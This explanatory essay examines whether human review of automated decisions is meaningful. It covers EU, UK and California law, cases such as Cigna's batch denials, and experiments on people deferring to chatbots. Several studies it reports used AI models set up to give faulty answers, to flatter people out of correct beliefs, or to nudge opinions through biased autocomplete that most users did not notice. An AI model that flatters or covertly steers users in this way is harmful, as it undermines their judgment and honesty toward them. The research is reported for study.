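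Signing a file that someone else prepared doesn't prove that the signer's autonomy is only apparent. Long before AI, junior clerks prepared files for senior officials to sign, and few people said that the clerks had decided. But the official could ask the clerk why there was nothing from the physiotherapist. Different clerks also leave out different things, whereas a filter that wrongly discards follow-up letters as duplicates will do so in every file in the country. Daniel would have a better claim to the decision if he regularly read a sample of the discarded pages, or if he could add an option to the list.

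### When the law says that a reviewer decided

Legislators and courts have had to judge clicks like Daniel's, but they do so to protect people like Marta. They examine the reviewer's part only to find out whether a human considered the case, so a reviewer can satisfy a legal test and still have less control than he thinks.

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

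*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes guidelines, first adopted by European data protection authorities in 2017, under which a company can't escape the rule by having an employee rubber-stamp decisions. Human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Daniel has the authority to change the decision, but he saw less than a tenth of the file.

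Uber's treatment of its drivers shows how much can depend on who makes each part of a decision. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer reviews. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them, as Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*.

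Whether that answers the complaint depends on what those people do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's earlier claim that its staff had reviewed deactivations, and concluded that Uber had not shown their role was much more than symbolic.

#### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the steps before a final lending decision in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

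The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". Since the score played a "determining role", the CJEU held that producing it was itself an automated decision. It also worried that if only the bank made a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of its scoring and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

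In terms of the seven steps, the Court traced the decision back from choosing to ranking. An assessor can do the same, but only with evidence of how strongly people draw on the score. The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved, so the ruling doesn't turn every score into a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Agreement between a bank's choices and the score doesn't prove that the bank relied on it, because the bank might have examined each applicant carefully and reached the same answer (the next section covers how to tell the difference).

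It is also unclear how far the ruling helps Marta. The Court's argument about the gap relied on three parties being involved, with one organisation producing the score and another making the choice. Daniel's office runs its own system, so it can't blame an outside agency for the ranking. But if caseworkers refuse almost everyone the system recommends refusing, the argument about a determining role applies to them too.

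Rijo explains that, under a later CJEU ruling from February 2025, organisations must describe to the affected person the procedure and principles they actually applied. They can't refuse simply by calling these a trade secret, and must submit that claim to the competent authority or a court.

#### The British test

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's approach. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, produced the decision. This helps in a case like Daniel's because it draws attention to the steps before the click.

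In return, the Act lets organisations make many more decisions automatically. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, but in Britain most significant decisions can now be automated if the people affected receive information and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matters for Marta. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

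The Act doesn't define "meaningful", and ministers can specify by regulation which cases count. In Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*, a law firm interprets the term as requiring that a human can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Daniel meets both conditions, which shows how weak they are by themselves, because they cover his power at the last step but not what he knew when he used it.

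The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision falls outside the rules on entirely automated processing if the process gives a human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Nobody has to use that opportunity, so Daniel's button would pass this test even if he clicked it without reading a page.

#### California and the EU AI Act

California's privacy regulator has written the most specific test of the reviewer's work. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to businesses, so they wouldn't cover Daniel's office, but an assessor could apply the test to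 any reviewer.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, rather than sorting decisions into human and automated ones. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations that use high-risk systems will still have to ensure that the overseers are competent, even after a recent revision of the Act.

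#### What is in force in December 2026

Several of these rules have changed recently or don't apply yet, and two EU reform packages have similar names. One is the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, but that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques already applies. The new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

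The other package would amend the GDPR and is still a proposal. The European Commission wanted to change Article 22, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that member states' early compromise text appeared to drop that change. Member states have since agreed on a negotiating position. The Brussels Times reported in October, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, that talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

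The new Act applies in Britain, but the guidance on it has been slower to arrive. Consultation on the ICO's draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), closed on 29 May, and the ICO planned to publish a final version over the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027.

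| Rule | What decides whether a human made the decision | How Daniel's click fares | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the review was meaningful, by someone with authority, competence and the relevant data | Probably fails, because he saw 12 pages of 140 | In force since May 2018 |
| SCHUFA ruling | Whether others draw so strongly on a score that it plays a determining role | Fails if refusal nearly always follows the ranking and the ruling covers in-house scores | Binding since December 2023 |
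| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether human involvement was meaningful, considering the extent of profiling | Uncertain, since profiling did most of the work | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| UK regulator's guidance, on one law firm's reading | Whether a human could influence the decision in time and had authority to change it | Passes | Draft published 31 March 2026; statutory code expected in 2027 |
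| California's rules | Whether the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the result | Would fail on the other relevant information | Approved September 2025; duties begin 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No test of single decisions; the system's design must allow effective oversight | Does not apply to the click itself | Begins 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |

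None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. That is understandable because some cases are simple, but review time is the easiest thing to measure. The rules that depend on human involvement also give the office an incentive to have a reviewer whether or not he reviews anything, because if Daniel's click counts as meaningful, Marta loses the protections that come with an automated decision.

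### Reviews that exist only on paper

The clearest example of such a reviewer comes from American health insurance. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, which the insurer Cigna used to check whether each test or procedure was on its list of those acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system flagged the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off, often in large batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

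At that rate, doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000. They would have spent 25,000 hours at five minutes each. No training could make a 1.2-second review meaningful, because nobody can open a patient's file in that time.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology that sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Those points are relevant to how much harm PxDx did, since a patient with an unexpected bill is better off than one who goes untreated, but they don't show that a doctor considered the claims.

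The Cigna doctors also differ from Daniel in that they knew they were not weighing each case. A former company doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." The patients, however, had reason to believe that a doctor had made a medical judgment. A nominal review can thus mislead the people it affects even when the reviewer knows it is nominal, and an assessor who interviews only the reviewer could miss this.

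Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law's effect depends on what those professionals do before they sign, since Cigna's denials already carried doctors' signatures.

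Human review of software decisions was nominal in Poland's job centres. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles using their registration data and interview answers. The profile determined what help they could get, and people with the third profile could get very little. Officially, the profile was only a recommendation, because a clerk could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Clerks had little time, some feared trouble with their superiors, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were.

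The low figure is suggestive but not conclusive by itself (the next section explains how to interpret override rates). A clerk who disliked where an interview was heading could have rephrased a question and obtained a different profile without recording an override. On the seven-step map, that clerk would have influenced the result at the gathering step and left no trace at the choosing step.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in June 2018, and the government abolished it in 2019. But the Tribunal objected mainly that ministers had set rules by regulation that Parliament should have put in a statute. A statute containing those rules could have met that objection without making the clerks any less passive.

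British evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on them without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's impact assessment for its draft guidance (2026) also notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Neither finding measures how many individual decisions went unreviewed.

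### Whether review can be made real

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks adding a reviewer can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues first that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Experiments show that they struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is and often defer to bad advice or override good advice.

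His second argument builds on this. Suppose critics say that a benefits algorithm is too unreliable to use. The government promises that a caseworker will check every result. This seems to answer the objection, so the office adopts a tool that it could not have justified without that promise. If the caseworker can't detect the errors, the promise has only made the tool seem more reliable. The caseworker is also the obvious person to blame when something goes wrong. In Marta's case that would be Daniel, who had 15 minutes and didn't know page 97 existed.

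One could object that Green's evidence shows only that bad review fails. Daniel may well find the letter if he has an hour for each case, is trained to recognise the system's typical mistakes, and is protected when he disagrees with it. The laws above reflect the same view where they mention authority and competence.

The best field evidence for this reply comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. For a time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families, and the workers didn't know. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the wrong scores with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even where overriding it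 required a supervisor's approval.

So people working under ordinary office pressures partly corrected errors that nobody had warned them about. This is evidence that human review is not always a formality. Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied the same county and found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

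Neither study varied time or training, so these results don't show that more of either would help Daniel. The Allegheny workers had taken part in the earlier steps. They took the calls themselves and could look through the family's records, so they had formed an impression of the case that didn't come from the score. When the score was wrong, they could compare it with that impression. Daniel can't do this, because he knows only what the system selected about Marta.

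An office that wants Daniel's review to be real should therefore start by changing what he does before he clicks. It could have him read the original claim and note a provisional view before he sees the ranking, and let him search the whole file. This would take more time, and offices usually buy these systems to save time.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system. For Daniel's office, that could mean a trial in which researchers hide known errors in test files and count how many the caseworkers find. If the caseworkers find almost none, the office shouldn't describe their clicks as a safeguard.

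## Testing whether a person's judgment affects the outcome

Daniel's office would learn more by planting errors in his test files than by counting how often he agrees with the system. If the system is usually right, a caseworker who studies every file and one who never opens one will both agree with it most of the time.

### Why agreement proves little

Suppose an AI judges 95% of yes-or-no cases correctly, and a person working alone judges 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right in 85.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.90) and both are wrong in 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10). A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so they also agree when both are wrong, and their separate judgments match in 86% of cases. Only agreement beyond 86% suggests that the person is deferring.

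If the person and the AI agree in 93% of cases, an assessor might estimate that the person defers in half of them, because 100% agreement in that half and 86% in the other average 93%. But their errors are often not independent, since a blurred scan or a badly completed claim form can mislead both. If the person is wrong in every case that the AI gets wrong, they will agree in 95% of cases without any deference, so the observed 93% is no evidence of deference.

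Override rates (the shares of cases in which people reject the AI's output) have the same weakness, since they are simply 100% minus the agreement rate. The Polish clerks' rate of under 1% is hard to reconcile with independent judgment unless clerks and software were both almost always right, or were wrong about the same people, which is possible because they used the same interview answers. A high override rate doesn't prove independence either. If a manager tells staff to reject one recommendation in twenty, the override rate will be 5% whatever the staff think of the cases.

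### Changing the advice at random

A stronger test is to vary the AI's advice at random and see whether decisions vary with it. Daniel's office could take 300 closed files and have the system recommend refusal in a random 100, an award in another 100, and nothing in the rest. Suppose caseworkers refuse 80% of claims when the system recommends refusal, 30% when it recommends an award, and 60% when it recommends nothing.

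The effect of the advice is the difference in choice rates between its two versions, here 80% minus 30%, or 50 percentage points. It would be 100 points if caseworkers always did what the system recommended, and zero if the recommendation made no difference. Because chance determines which files get which advice, weak claims and confusing forms should be about equally common in each group, so shared errors can't produce the gap. With 100 files in each group, the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

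If nobody does the opposite of what the system recommends, 30% of the claims would be refused under either version, 20% would be awarded under either version, and the remaining 50% would follow the system's recommendation. Caseworkers with no advice refused 60% of claims, so for every 100 claims where the system recommended refusal, it added only 20 refusals to the 60 that would have happened anyway. Some of those 60 resemble the choice of Frankfurt's Jones, since the caseworker would have refused without advice, although the opposite advice would have changed the result. An assessor who leaves out the group without advice can't separate these refusals from the ones the system caused.

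The same method would work for the banks in the SCHUFA case, where an assessor could show loan officers identical applications with different scores. The fault in Allegheny County accidentally created a version of this test, but without randomisation.

An office should use closed files so that no real claimant suffers from bad advice, but caseworkers who know they are taking part in a test may read more carefully than usual. The result also describes only the group as a whole, so the office can't use it to identify which 20 refusals came from the system.

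Changing the advice can also have a large effect on people who are still using their judgment. If one version mentions the physiotherapist's letter on page 97 and the other doesn't, a caseworker who decides differently is responding to evidence. Comparing right advice with wrong advice helps show whether people are judging it. Someone who accepts the right advice and rejects the wrong advice will be equally accurate with both, whereas someone who can't tell them apart will be right only when the AI is right.

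### Right and wrong answers from the same chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, made this comparison in three experiments with 1,372 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used seven puzzles of a kind that has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10. The participants got reworded puzzles so that they couldn't answer from memory.

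In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same screen. Those with the chatbot could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and with a short explanation each time.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones, so they did notice some errors.

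Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, while their accuracy rose by less. If the chatbot's correct and faulty answers were equally common, people using it got about 51% right, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. People who happened to get more faulty answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

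People varied widely around these averages. In Study 1, they were much more likely to follow faulty advice if they trusted AI more, and much less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

#### Time pressure and rewards

Study 2 gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. All participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle but one, which measured their unaided performance. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because unanswered puzzles counted as wrong. Participants with the time limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than the others (on 49.9% of puzzles versus 53.9%) and followed its faulty answers about as often.

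Participants in the first two studies may not have thought hard about the puzzles because they had nothing to gain, so Study 3 added rewards and feedback. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot and it gave a faulty answer, they rejected that answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often.

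The table gives accuracy in both studies for people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. The unaided figures come from the one puzzle that all participants answered alone.

| Condition | Unaided | With correct advice | With faulty advice | Gap between correct and faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 59.6 points |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 59.2 points |
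| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 50.4 points |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 44.2 points |

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but barely changed the gap. Rewards and feedback more than doubled the override rate for faulty answers, but narrowed the gap by only about 6 points. Among all participants, including those who rarely used the chatbot, the gap narrowed from 37.8 points to 35.5, a change too small to distinguish from chance. An office that trained its caseworkers and then cited a doubled override rate as evidence of their independence could therefore be overstating its success.

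### How much one consultation matters

In Study 1, participants solved 71.0% of puzzles when the chatbot had a correct answer and 31.5% when it had a faulty one. This 39.5-point gap understates the effect of reading the chatbot's answer, because participants consulted it on an average of only 53.6% of puzzles (54.4% when its answer was correct and 52.8% when it was faulty). Dividing 39.5 by 0.536 gives about 74, so on puzzles where participants consulted the chatbot, correct rather than faulty advice raised their chance of a correct answer by roughly 74 percentage points.

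This calculation assumes that the advice has no effect when people don't open the chat. If so, all 39.5 points of the gap must come from the 53.6% of puzzles on which people asked. The assumption is plausible because the hidden instructions affected an answer that participants who didn't open the chat never saw. A chatbot on the screen might make people lazier even if they don't open it, but the effect would be the same whether the unread answer was right or wrong, so it wouldn't change the gap. In Study 2, people who consulted the chatbot once or never also did about equally well on both kinds of puzzle.

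The follow rates give a similar figure. People who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time. When its answer was faulty, 20.2% rejected it, so at most that share can have been right. Their accuracy was therefore at least 72.5 points lower when the chatbot was wrong.

The assumption would be less safe in an office. A colleague might tell Daniel about a recommendation he hasn't opened, or the system might put the claims it recommends refusing at the bottom of his list.

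The 74 points also apply only to puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot, which they probably did more often when they were unsure. The effect might be smaller if everyone had to read the advice. An assessor should use the 39.5 points to judge the effect of introducing the chatbot to a group, and the 74 points to judge how much an answer matters when somebody reads it.

### Surrender, offloading and being persuaded

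Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but keeps reasoning. For example, someone planning a budget is offloading if they use a calculator for the sums, but surrendering if they ask a chatbot what to cut and follow its suggestion without considering whether it makes sense.

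Surrender and offloading differ in what happens in a person's head, which Shaw and Nave did not observe but inferred from people's answers. Across their studies, when people consulted the chatbot and its answer was faulty, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which the researchers counted as surrender. People rejected the faulty answer and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, which the researchers counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, people rejected it but were still wrong.

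Both labels are doubtful. The faulty answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "surrendered" would have given the same answer without help. Agreement rates have the same problem, but the 74-point estimate avoids it by comparing the two versions of the advice. The label "offloading" is even odder, because a person who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone hasn't handed anything over.

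The answers also don't show how closely participants examined the chatbot's explanation. A participant might have read it twice and tried but failed to find a mistake, in which case she was wrong because of the AI but still used her judgment.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that explanations matter. Students first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then got advice on five of the questions from a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. Because the students had already answered, the researchers could see who changed their answers.

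In the third of these experiments, with 420 students, the last piece of advice always contradicted the correct answer each student was most confident in. 17% switched to the wrong answer when the advice only stated that it was correct, compared with 42% when they could discuss the question with the model for up to five minutes.

Much of the model's influence therefore came from what it said in the conversation, and less came from simple deference to an AI's answer. This doesn't show that the students were weighing good reasons, since the answers the model defended were false and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success across the experiments. Being flattered out of a correct answer differs from surrender in Shaw and Nave's sense, but by Mele's standard it is at least as worrying, because flattery bypasses a person's judgment about the question.

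### When following the AI is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is statistically better than oneself can be the best policy. Their Study 1 results support this, because people with access to the chatbot did slightly better on average than people without it (about 51% against 45.8%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If people had treated a less reliable chatbot the same way, access to it would still have raised their average score as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

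Participants also had no particular reason to expect sabotage. If chatbots had usually given them correct answers before, it was reasonable to follow this one, even though the researchers had set it up to mislead them.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, argue that when advice is good, a decline in independent judgment is hard to tell apart from an efficient division of labour. They therefore chose questions that the AI would nearly always get wrong, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Without rewards, people who had no AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people who had it got 9.2%. Some of those with the AI must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

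This shows that participants did worse when they followed the AI, but it doesn't quite show that following it was unreasonable. They didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI gets wrong, and they may have seen no reason to doubt its answer about a cartoon turtle.

Whether it is reasonable to keep deferring to an adviser depends on whether people would notice if it became unreliable. Jones and colleagues tested this by varying how often the model had been right. In their first experiment, the students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the last question, where the model always disagreed with them, 95% of those who had seen it be right four times adopted its answer, as did 61% of those who had seen it be wrong four times. The students were very unsure about these questions, so about 40% of them would have switched by chance.

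In the second experiment, which left out the feedback, a model that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of the students, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. The students who had the always-wrong model said afterwards that it made more mistakes than the always-right model, so they had some suspicion, but it didn't affect what they did. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and confirmed that people adjusted to the model's record only when someone told them the answers.

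No direct replication of Shaw and Nave's experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026, but the two later studies help clarify the results of Study 3. That study offered rewards and feedback together, so it can't show which of them made people more selective. The students' results suggest that feedback helps by itself. Marcoccia and colleagues report that rewards do too. They paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. Those participants asked for advice less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% in one experiment, though this was still well below what people managed without the AI.

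The experiments show that the AI's answer often determined the participants' answers, but not whether the participants had only apparent autonomy, because nobody asked them whether the answer was their own work or the chatbot's. Higher confidence doesn't settle the matter, since a person may be confident in an answer because she knows that it came from ChatGPT. In that case she has delegated the puzzle, whereas her autonomy is only apparent if she thinks that she solved it herself. An assessor who runs a randomised test should therefore add a question that Shaw and Nave left out, such as "Would you have given the same answer if the AI had recommended the other one?", and compare the replies with the measured effect.

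### From puzzles to personal choices

Unlike a puzzle, Ruth's choice of career has no correct answer. The randomised test still works in such cases, because it only compares how often people choose an option under two versions of the advice. But an assessor can no longer compare how often people follow good advice with how often they follow bad advice, which helped to separate judgment from deference.

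The size of the effect could easily differ too. Jones and colleagues found that people were harder to persuade when they began with a confident answer. The model persuaded most of the students on the questions they were least sure of, but fewer than half on the questions they had answered correctly with the most confidence. If values work the same way, a chatbot would have little effect on someone with a settled view of her marriage and a much larger effect on someone like Ben, who had spent two months unsure whether he loved his girlfriend.

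Personal choices differ from puzzles in two other ways that suggest the experiments could understate the problem. Feedback allowed the students to adjust, but people rarely get prompt feedback on a career change or a break-up. Deferring to a chatbot is also harder to defend as a sensible bet. A chatbot can build a record of being right about arithmetic, but it has no comparable record on whether Ruth should stop teaching, and she knows things about what she wants that it can learn only from her.

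On the other hand, people may guard personal choices more closely than answers to a laboratory puzzle. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they used only one type of task and that each person took part only once. An assessor can't assume from their results that advice about how to live would have a 74-point effect, or anything near it.

The company behind Ruth's assistant could run a trial with users who say they are seriously considering two careers. For each user, it could randomly select which career the assistant presents first and in more detail, record which one the user chooses, and tell the user about the trial afterwards. If presenting a career this way raised the share of users who chose it by 5 percentage points, Ruth's own account of her decision would deserve a good deal of trust. If it raised the share by 60 points, Ruth might still be one of the people who would have chosen data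 analysis either way, but the company could no longer say that its users simply make up their own minds.

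## Testing whether AI shaped what a person believes, and whether they noticed

A trial of Ruth's assistant would show how many users it moved towards a career, but not which of their beliefs changed or whether they noticed. An assessor needs to know both, because people can't discount an influence they haven't noticed.

### How an assistant can change a belief

An assistant can change what someone believes by choosing which information to present. Ruth's assistant hardly mentioned part-time teaching, so she compared fewer options than she had. Such choices may even affect how people describe themselves. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves with help from a model trained to suggest sentences about interests, work or hospitality. The results suggested that the model's training affected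 which topics people wrote about.

Knowing a subject well may not protect someone from being influenced by AI without noticing. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, points out that a neuroscientist can tell when an AI's comment on her grant proposal gets the science wrong, but that noticing a shift in her sense of the problem is a different skill. She could reject every suggestion and still end up working on the questions the AI raised.

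Framing changes what facts seem to mean without changing the facts. Ruth's tiredness could be presented as a sign that she has outgrown teaching or that she has had a bad year. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose traits for male and female characters after reading short descriptions by GPT-3.5. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped than before, and descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. The descriptions also told readers something about the characters, so the experiment doesn't separate framing from information, and the two usually occur together outside the laboratory too.

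A writing assistant can also supply the words people use to express their views. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that writers endorsed AI versions of their political opinions despite objecting to many of the distortions that AI introduces. When writers weren't warned that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, they edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's writing to their own 57.8% of the time. The warning didn't reliably change either figure. The writers may have accepted some distortion in return for clearer prose, which is reasonable if they still know what they think.

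Agreement adds no facts or arguments, but it can turn a doubt into a conclusion, as it may have done for Ben.

Finally, people can come to want whatever is on offer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human and were then given one. The AI did better than human partners mainly among people who had wanted an AI, but talking to it shifted preferences even among people who hadn't. The shift could be ordinary learning, since people often dislike things they have never tried. It looks more like adaptation to what is available if the new preference lasts only while the alternatives are absent, so an assessor should offer them again and check whether the preference remains.

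### Biased suggestions while people write

The best evidence on the effect of AI-supplied words comes from two related pieces of research. In the earlier one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that continued their sentences in grey text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good and to the other that it was bad.

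People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good. Convenience explains some of this effect, since it was largest among people who finished quickly. But the assistant also affected how participants answered a survey afterwards without help. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

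Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those whose existing views were supported by the assistant's suggestions said that the suggestions were not reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% of those whose views were opposed. When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, 34% of the first group and 20% of the second agreed.

Most of the people who denied any influence on their views may have been right, because the assistant could have produced the 10-point difference in the survey by changing one answer in ten. To find out, an assessor needs to know what each person thought beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask until afterwards, because stating an opinion first might have committed people to it. The opinions that people remembered having held leaned slightly towards the assistant's side, so participants may have partly misremembered what they originally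 thought.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, the second of which corrected this weakness. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about whether schools should use standardised tests. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the three main groups. One wrote alone, and another had autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, about 24 words at a time, which they could accept with the tab key. The third saw the AI's arguments as a plain list before writing. The final survey included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

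People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. This average doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Half of them could have moved by a whole point, or one in eight could have moved from one end of the scale to the other.

The plain list had a weaker effect, which suggests that the arguments account for only part of the shift. Williams-Ceci offered Dolan several explanations for the rest. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it, as they would infer another writer's. Writing may also have kept them thinking about the assistant's arguments. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

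About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. This counts against explanations that rely on people adopting the AI's sentences. But people who type their own sentences while a suggestion is displayed in grey still have to consider it, if only to reject it. In the 2023 experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none began further from its position than average, and the shift among them may be an underestimate.

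The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that when a participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants again moved towards the position the AI suggested, while the control group's opinions did not change. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

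The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others right afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. One reason may be that writers who get a general warning still don't know which of their thoughts came from the biased suggestions.

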